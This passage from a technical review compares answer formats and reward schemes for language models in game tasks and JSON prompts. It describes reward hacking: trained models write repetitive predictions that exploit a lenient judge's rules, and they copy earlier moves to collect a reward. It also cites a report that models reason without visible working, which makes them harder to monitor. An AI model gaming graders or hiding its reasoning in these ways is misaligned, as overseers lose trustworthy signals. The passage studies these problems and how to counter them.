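In this later study, models that wrote the two fields scored higher than models that reasoned freely, by 0.41 to 0.27 in Sokoban and 0.43 to 0.30 in FrozenLake. The gap may reflect the training method as well as the format. Liu and colleagues describe their free-reasoning version as an extension of a plain training method that Wang and colleagues had found faulty, because it also trained the model to reproduce the images it was shown. The free-reasoning version may have kept that fault. The action-only row doesn't resolve the question, because its scores match those of a VAGEN baseline that wrote both fields and used the faulty method.

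The training method can affect the score more than the format does. Among the VAGEN runs that wrote both fields but got no reward for correct ones, the Sokoban score ranged from 0.18 to 0.61 across training methods. Across the five formats, it ranged only from 0.41 to 0.61.

### Words, grids or coordinates

When training with the two-field format, Wang and colleagues used three notations to describe the position in the observation: ordinary sentences, a grid of symbols like the one above, and a dictionary of labelled coordinates such as "player_position: (4, 2)".

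| Notation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | – |
| Dictionary of coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had too little prior knowledge of symbol grids to use them well, and that it couldn't read exact coordinates reliably from a picture. The robot-arm prompt listed the objects' coordinates, so the model only had to match each one to an object in the picture, and in that task the dictionary did as well as plain language. The difference of 0.03 would be one test case if there were 32.

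This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain the FrozenLake result. The model also had to read FrozenLake from a picture, yet the dictionary beat the symbol grid there and did much better than it had in Sokoban. Each notation had only one training run, so the order of the two formal notations could be due to chance.

In Sokoban, the model scored about half as much when it wrote the dictionary as when it wrote nothing before the move. This would make sense if the coordinates were often wrong and the model relied on them, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the coordinates were right. The strict format itself could also have caused part of the drop, since researchers have measured such losses outside games.

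Plain-language descriptions are also easier to get right than coordinates because they can be vague, but they give the model less information about which move to make. "The player is above the box" is true whether the box is one square away or three. In the position above, the player needs two steps down. If the box were directly below the player, one step would be enough, but the same observation would still be correct.

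Coordinates are ambiguous unless their order is stated, as the paper's illustration of the three notations happens to show. The dictionary puts the player at [0,0] and the target at [2,0]. The target is below the player if the first number is the row, which matches the accompanying sentence, but to the right if it is the column, which matches the accompanying grid. The three descriptions can't all be of the same position. A designer who asks for coordinates should state the order in the prompt and check that the marking program uses the same one.

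### Paying for correct fields

The format reward pays for a field's presence. Wang and colleagues then added a reward for its accuracy:

r = βₛ · match(ŝₜ, sₜ) + βᵥᵥ · match(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

Here ŝₜ is the state the model describes in turn t and sₜ is the true state, while ŝₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁ are the predicted and true next states. Each match is scored from 0 to 1, and both weights β are 0.5. A turn with two correct fields receives 1 point on top of the format reward.

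A program turns the true positions from the game into sentences, for example that the box is above the player and in the same column. A second language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judges whether the field agrees with these sentences. The researchers had first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, but it was too insensitive to spatial detail.

Unlike GAMEBoT's marking program, this judge has to interpret free text, and its instructions are lenient:

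- A description needs to state only one relationship, such as where the box is relative to the player. If the two are diagonal to each other, two of the four direction words are acceptable, so a guess would pass half the time.
- The true state given to the judge in Sokoban covers the player, the box and the target but no walls. A model could lose by pushing the box into a corner and still get full marks for its description.
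- In FrozenLake, the judge must accept any prediction if the player has reached the goal.
- In Sokoban, the judge must accept a prediction immediately "if the box and target are at same position". The instruction doesn't specify whether this means in the game or in the prediction. On the second reading, a model could earn the reward every turn by writing that the box will reach the target.

### Giving each turn its own credit

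A reward for each turn helps little if training can't connect it to that turn. The basic version of VAGEN gives the whole reward at the end of the game, and training passes it back through every word the model wrote. An accurate description in turn 1 then gets little credit if the model blunders in turn 3.

Wang and colleagues therefore calculated credit in two stages. A second model, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Let Vₜ be its estimate after reading the model's reply in turn t, and let rₜ be the total reward for that turn. Then

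δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The first line measures how much better or worse a turn went than the critic predicted. The second adds a share of the results from later turns. γ sets how much future reward counts, and λ sets how far back credit goes. Training makes replies with a positive Aₜ more likely and those with a negative Aₜ less likely. In the second stage, the program attaches Aₜ to the last token of the turn and passes it back through that turn's earlier tokens.

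Suppose the critic predicts 6 more points after a reply. The reply follows the format and fills in both fields correctly, earning 1.5 points, but its move pushes the box into an awkward position, and after the next reply the critic predicts only 2 more points. With γ = 1, and ignoring the small cost per step, δ = 1.5 + 2 − 6 = −2.5. Correct fields therefore don't make up for a bad move, as long as the critic can detect that the move is bad.

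With the accuracy reward and turn-level credit together, Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.79. The other tasks started higher and improved less: FrozenLake went from 0.71 to 0.74, navigation from 0.79 to 0.81, and the robot arm from 0.91 to 0.97. In the later study by Liu and colleagues, the same additions raised Sokoban from 0.41 to 0.52 and FrozenLake from 0.43 to 0.54. The gain in Sokoban has therefore appeared in two studies, unlike the effects of most formats.

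It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from correct fields, because Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy reward and turn-level credit separately but show only how success changed during training, not final test scores. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the basic version. Turn-level credit alone gave large gains in some tasks but made training unstable in others. Training was most stable when the two were combined.

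The paper's appendix also tests turn-level credit on free reasoning, which has no fields to score. The success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.62 in one test and stayed at 0.43 in another. Better credit assignment can therefore produce a gain as large as the one in Sokoban without scored fields, though not reliably.

The gain also depends on the model. In Sokoban, both additions together raised the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL from 0.63 to 0.92, but raised InternVL3-2B, a small model from another family, only from 0.36 to 0.39. Perhaps a model has to read the picture fairly well before rewards for describing it help much.

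Wang and colleagues emphasise that their trained 3B model scored 0.82 overall, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.75 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.67. This comparison has no bearing on the formats, because the 3B model had practised these five tasks and the others had not. The larger models also used free reasoning, and several, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were limited to 150 or 400 tokens per reply. Practice without any reasoning raised the 3B model's Sokoban score from 0.14 to 0.57, so training can produce a large gain whatever the format. The Stanford AI Lab's post nevertheless presents the result as evidence that training with these fields works better than making models larger. Testing the fields requires comparing trained models with each other, such as the one that scored 0.76 with both fields and the one that scored 0.67 with free reasoning. The scores for GPT-5 and the other large models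 date from 2025, and Liu and colleagues list the same figures without testing newer models.

### Descriptions written to please the judge

During training, a model can learn to exploit a weak scoring method, earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern most clearly in FrozenLake, where a gift marks the goal. Early in training, the model wrote varied and often confused predictions about holes, corners and directions. Later, it often predicted only that the player would be at the position of the gift. The player did reach the gift in one printed example, but in another the goal was still above and to the right.

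The judge's rules suggest why training would favor this sentence. The judge should reject it whenever the player has not reached the goal, because it names no direction, but on the winning turn the judge accepts any prediction. A model that writes the sentence every turn therefore gets the reward whenever it wins, without predicting anything, and may get more if the judge makes mistakes.

In the late Sokoban replies, the model similarly wrote that the player would move left and push the box left to the target, or move right and push it right, in positions where the target ended up above the box.

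Repetitive wording doesn't prove reward hacking. Replies became shorter and more uniform during training even without the accuracy reward, and a standard sentence can be accurate if the right direction is filled in. Repetition becomes a problem when the description stays the same even though the position has changed. Wang and colleagues saw this more often with turn-level credit, which makes training better at finding whatever earns reward, including errors the judge misses.

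They developed two countermeasures. In the first, a language model only converts the description into a dictionary of objects and relationships. A program then compares the dictionary with the true state using F1, the measure that GAMEBoT uses for lists of squares. A vague description scores low because it yields few correct entries. The second countermeasure penalizes repetition. The program tracks the model's most frequent sentences and subtracts 0.1 points when a reply matches one of them and its F1 is below a threshold (0.7 in Sokoban), so the model can repeat accurate sentences without penalty.

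Both ideas are sensible, but Wang and colleagues don't compare results with and without them. The F1 score is probably more important, because a penalty of 0.1 is small next to the 0.5 points a field can earn. Wang and colleagues also suggest rejecting replies that fail simple checks, such as whether the reply mentions a valid move.

A model can also learn the fields before reinforcement learning begins. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) first has an agent that plays in text collect its own games, then trains it to reproduce the descriptions of current and next states in them. This stage uses no judge, so the model can't learn to exploit one. Reinforcement learning can still change what the model writes afterward.

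### A field that explains the previous move

Liu and colleagues added a field for identifying the previous move. At the start of each turn, the model compares its descriptions of the last two states and works out which move led from one to the other. The program has a record of the model's move, so it can mark the field without a judge.

The model gives every possible move a score from −5 to 5 for how well it explains the change. The reward is

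r = (score of the actual move − highest score of any other move) / 10

Suppose the player moved right, and the model gives 4 to "right", 1 to "up" and −3 to the other two. The reward is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the model gives −5 to "right" and 5 to "left", the reward is −1.

With this field, success rose from 0.41 to 0.58 in Sokoban and from 0.43 to 0.75 in FrozenLake. The paper is unclear about how much of this gain came without the field's own reward. It defines the version that scored 0.58 and 0.75 as having only task and format rewards, but uses 0.58 as the reference when it varies the weight of the field's reward.

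The model hacked the reward even though there was an exact answer to mark against. When it could see its earlier replies, it copied the move from them instead of working it out, and the benefit disappeared (0.39 in Sokoban and 0.40 in FrozenLake). Liu and colleagues got the higher scores by showing the model only the two descriptions when it scored the moves. But the model also writes those descriptions and could learn to mention the move in them. Too large a reward also did harm. At the highest weight they tried, the model earned nearly all of the new reward but solved only 29% of Sokoban puzzles.

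The gain may also come from fewer wasted moves rather than a better understanding of the game. The new reward discourages such moves because when the player walks into a wall, nothing changes, so no move stands out as the explanation and the reward is low. With this reward, over 95% of the model's moves in Sokoban had a useful effect, compared with 80% at best for the two-field format. A good control would be a small penalty for any move that leaves the board unchanged, which would discourage the same waste without an extra field.

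## JSON, strict schemas and hidden reasoning

A strict notation, such as the coordinate dictionary in Sokoban, may itself lower a model's success rate. Researchers have directly measured how such formats affect accuracy, though mostly on mathematics, science and logic questions. Long, detailed templates sharply lowered some models' accuracy, while a short template with one reasoning field before the answer barely lowered it. Models that reason before their visible reply lose less accuracy, but their fields may only record a decision the model has already made.

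### Reasoning, fields and syntax

Prompt comparisons often change three things at once: whether the model reasons before it answers, whether it fills in named fields, and whether its reply must follow a fixed syntax, usually JSON, a text format that stores data as labels and values inside braces. None of these requires the others. GAMEBoT's prompts have named fields without JSON, and a JSON reply can contain a paragraph of free reasoning or no reasoning at all.

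Designers can also impose JSON more or less strictly:

| Method | What it guarantees | Where the model can reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, since the model can ignore it | Before the JSON or inside it |
| JSON mode, a setting that many providers offer | Valid JSON, but no particular fields | Inside the JSON |
| Strict schema | The listed fields, usually in the listed order | Only in fields that the schema includes |
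| Forced function call | A call to a named function, such as play(row, column) | In practice, only in the function's arguments |

Strict schemas rely on constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the rule for each new token xₜ, where G is the grammar of the required format:

p(xₜ | earlier tokens, G) ∝ p(xₜ | earlier tokens) · 1[xₜ is valid under G]

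The last factor is 1 for a token that the format allows and 0 for any other. The program therefore deletes the forbidden tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

Restricting the output format can change the move a model chooses. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 90% of the time, "down" 6% and "up" 4%, and that replies starting with "I" always go on to choose "up". Without restrictions, the model goes up 94% of the time. If the program allows only the words "up" and "down", the probability of "down" becomes 0.06/0.10, or 60%. This happens because the restriction depends only on whether a token fits the format, not on which move the blocked reasoning would have led to.

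In a game, the program could also block every illegal move. This would prevent forfeits but hide mistakes from the outcome score. For example, a model that misread the board and tried to play on an occupied square would have to play on a legal one instead. Designers who do this should record how often the program blocked the model's first choice.

### Which field comes first

Here are two possible replies for the tic-tac-toe position in which O must block at (2,2):

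```
{"reasoning": "X would complete the right-hand column at (2,2).",
 "move": "(2,2)"}

{"move": "(2,2)",
 "reasoning": "X would complete the right-hand column at (2,2)."}
```

A program that looks up "move" gets the same answer from both templates, but for a left-to-right model the second is in effect an action-only prompt.

JSON mode doesn't fix the order of the fields, so a model may put the answer before the reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a task called Last Letter, which is to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, the model put the answer first in every reply. Its low score on that task is therefore weak evidence that JSON itself harms performance.

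### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

Tam and colleagues tested five models of the time. The models answered in JSON mode, followed an instruction to use a format, or answered in prose and then converted the answer. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning and that stricter ones generally do more harm. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. Choosing a move resembles both classification and reasoning tasks, since the legal moves form a short list but finding the best one may take calculation.

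Some of the evidence for harm is weaker than it looks. On grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when it could write any JSON and 23% when it had to follow a particular schema. But the paper also lists a parsing-error rate of 60% for Haiku's JSON replies on those problems, so broken syntax may explain much of the drop. Results for GPT-4o mini, which supported strict schemas, also contradict the rule that stricter is worse:

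| Task | Prose | JSON mode | Strict schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The strict schema beat the looser JSON mode on all three tasks.

A rebuttal came from .txt, a company that promotes structured generation. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt points out that the prose and JSON-mode prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or the fields, or identify the tool. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy in mathematics was 0.78 with enforcement and 0.77 without it, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 in Last Letter, and 0.44 and 0.41 for shuffled objects.

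The criticism of the prompts is sound, but the rerun doesn't establish Kurt's claim that enforcement improves reasoning. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the gap is six answers, which could easily be chance. Both Last Letter results also come from a prompt that requested JSON. They show that enforcing the format did no visible harm once the model had been told about it, but they don't show whether requesting JSON did any harm.

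### *The Format Tax*: the cost of requesting a format

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They used ten models and four tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. For the first three, they compared free replies with replies in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats shown in the paper all put the reasoning before the answer, so field order can't explain the losses in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on those three tasks and the change in percentage points, with hidden reasoning switched off.

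| Model | Free reply | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
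| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights, and all of them lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss came from requesting a format, which lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points in a direct comparison with the same prompt. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy from the request, but GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost about as much as the open models. On writing tasks, asking for LaTeX lowered quality by 5 to 16 points in all five models tested.

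GPT-5.4 nano's large loss under enforcement came from the formats other than JSON. In mathematics with enforced XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it often wrote placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem, where the answer belonged. These replies followed the required format, so game scoring that counts only unreadable replies as failures could miss similar ones.

Enforcement matters more in a game than these accuracy scores suggest. It raised the open models' share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues recovered answers from invalid replies where they could, but a game program might reject those replies. If validity and correctness were independent, a program that accepted only valid replies would get a correct answer 32% of the time without enforcement and 51% with it.

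Shorter reasoning may be part of the cause. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

On the logic puzzles, a required reasoning field sometimes helped by making the model reason at all. OLMo 3.1 32B gave a quick guess in 16% of its free replies, and a reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start its free replies by filling in a table of the solution before working through the clues. A JSON reasoning field made it work through the clues in order. A reasoning field might also help in games with several interacting constraints, especially when a model tends to commit to a move early.

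Lee and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model answers freely and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with writing the formatted answer directly, and worsened it in 2. Accuracy was also about 2 points higher on average than for the free replies. The second call included the question again, so the model may have corrected some answers while converting them. In a game, this method would require a second call on every turn.

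A single call can also separate the two stages. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding. A game version could constrain only the text after a label such as "MOVE:".

### How large a template can a model handle?

The number of fields matters as well as the syntax. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested four models on 100 hard competition problems, using answer templates of increasing size. The largest template required the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known and unknown values, name possible pitfalls, check every step and suggest another method, all in JSON. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs except where noted.

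| Template | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 92 | 86 | 56 | 59 |
| Answer only, in JSON | 92 | 90 | 17 | 54 |
| One reasoning field, then the answer | 96 | 90 | 59 | 58 |
| Approach and steps, then the answer | 94 | 86 | 54 | 47 |
| Largest template | 93 (one run) | 55 | 42 | 36 |

Including one reasoning field before the answer lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Leaving that field out cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to 17%. With the answer-only template, the other three models did surprisingly well, and GPT-4o mini beat the stronger GPT-4o by a wide margin. These three models may have written out their reasoning anyway. The models were told to reply only in JSON, but nothing enforced this, and the scoring program could take the last number in any reply as the answer.

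Fan separated the effect of the questions from that of the JSON syntax by putting the same questions into a prompt that asked for prose under plain headings. GPT-4o mini scored 62% with free reasoning, 54% with the prose version and 34% with the JSON version. The extra questions therefore account for about 9 of the 28 points lost, and the JSON for about 19. Comparisons of structured prompts in games rarely include such a control, so they rarely show whether a low score comes from a poor choice of fields or from the notation.

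Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in the same comparison, mainly because it ran out of tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 53% to 84%, close to the 89% it reached with free reasoning. GPT-4o mini had no truncated replies and gained almost nothing from a higher limit.

A separate run compared the ways of obtaining JSON from GPT-4o mini:

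| Method | Accuracy | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Largest template, requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The 9-point loss in JSON mode could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the collapse under forced function calls could not. Fan attributes the collapse to the model having no room to reason before the call. However, 328 tokens is far more than a bare number needs, so the function's arguments probably contained some reasoning. Fan's printed prompts don't include the function's definition, so it is unclear whether the answer came before that reasoning.

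Function calls did not lower the score when the model could write text first. When GPT-4o was free to decide whether to call the function, it wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 replies and scored 57%, compared with 56% with free reasoning. A game that takes moves through function calls should therefore allow text before the call, or at least put a reasoning argument before the move.

Fan also tested delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem in prose and then rewrites the solution as JSON in the same reply. This recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. But the delayed version used a much smaller template, with only a restatement, the steps and the answer. The smaller template may explain part of the recovery, since a single reasoning field without delay did about as well as free reasoning.

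Fan's main conclusion is that models lose accuracy when the problem is already hard for them. The evidence broadly supports this, though the results for the strongest models are hard to interpret. Sonnet scored 93% with the largest template but 60% and 63% in later reruns, which Fan attributes to a change at the provider. On a harder set of 133 problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

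The effect of JSON also depended on the type of question. It raised Haiku's score by 15 points on law questions, where Fan suggests that the template helped by making the model examine each option. It lowered the score by 13 points on physics questions, which need a chain of calculations. By analogy, a template might help more with comparing a few candidate moves than with calculating a long line, but each result comes from a single run of 100 questions.

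None of these experiments involves a game. The problems are single questions with one correct answer, whereas a game requires many replies in a row, and a position often has several good moves. The losses may differ in size for games, so an experimenter would have to measure them again on game positions.

### TextAtari: a "thought process" field before the action

The closest game evidence comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextAtari*, who turned 23 Atari games into text. At each step, a program reads the positions of objects and the score from the game's memory and describes them in sentences. Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) played under three kinds of prompt:

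- The basic prompt asks for one valid action and nothing else.
- The chain-of-thought prompt requires JSON with two fields, "thought process" and then "action".
- The reflection prompt uses the same two fields. After each game, the model also reviews its mistakes and writes a new plan, which later prompts include.

The basic prompts printed in the paper also request JSON, so the comparison mainly tests the reasoning field and gives little evidence of how much JSON syntax hurts performance.

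Li and colleagues report that neither the reasoning field nor the reflections helped consistently, and that the effect varied greatly between models and games. They chart relative changes by model and prompt but do not tabulate the scores or report the reasoning field's overall effect for any of the three models. Adding a game manual or a record of expert play helped more reliably, with average improvements of over 100%.

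Such percentages can mislead when the scores are very low. In more than 90% of the scenarios, the models scored less than a tenth of what people score, so even a doubled score would usually be poor. Each run also lasted only 1,000 steps, which is little more than three minutes of play at about five descriptions per second. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, a model might score nothing in that time with either prompt, which would hide the benefit of a useful field.

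The chain-of-thought prompt also adds worked examples and, where space allows, records of earlier reasoning and recent moves. These additions could explain a gain, or a loss if the longer prompt hurts performance.

### When the model reasons before its visible reply

All of this changes for a model with hidden reasoning. Such a model first writes reasoning h, which the prompt's format doesn't govern, then the visible fields f and finally the move a:

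p(h, f, a) = p(h) · p(f | h) · p(a | h, f)

Both the fields and the move depend on h. If the model has already chosen a move in its hidden reasoning, the fields may only restate or justify that choice. Fields can also be missing even when the reasoning was sound, as probably happened with DeepSeek R1 in Connect Four.

Hidden reasoning also reduces the harm a required format does to scores, because the model can do its main work before it starts writing in that format. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, requiring a format changed the open models' average scores on each task by −11 to +3 points without hidden reasoning and by −3 to +8 points with it. The amount of hidden reasoning depended mostly on the question rather than the format, and less than 3% of its sentences mentioned formatting. Opus 4.7's score in JSON likewise rose from 91.0% to 94.7% when Fan switched on extended thinking, though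 that gain is only five answers.

Switching off hidden reasoning no longer ensures that a model makes a snap decision. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's study *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

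A field can still affect the move of a model with hidden reasoning, even if the visible text comes too late to matter. The model reads the instructions before it starts to reason. If they require it to list the opponent's winning squares, it may look for them in its hidden reasoning and find a threat it would otherwise have missed.

An experimenter could test this with three prompts on the same positions. One requires the list before the move, one after it, and one doesn't mention the list. If the model plays equally well with the list before or after the move, but worse without it, the benefit comes from the instruction. If it plays better only when the list comes first, the written list itself probably helps. Equal results under all three prompts would suggest that the list serves only as a record for people to read.
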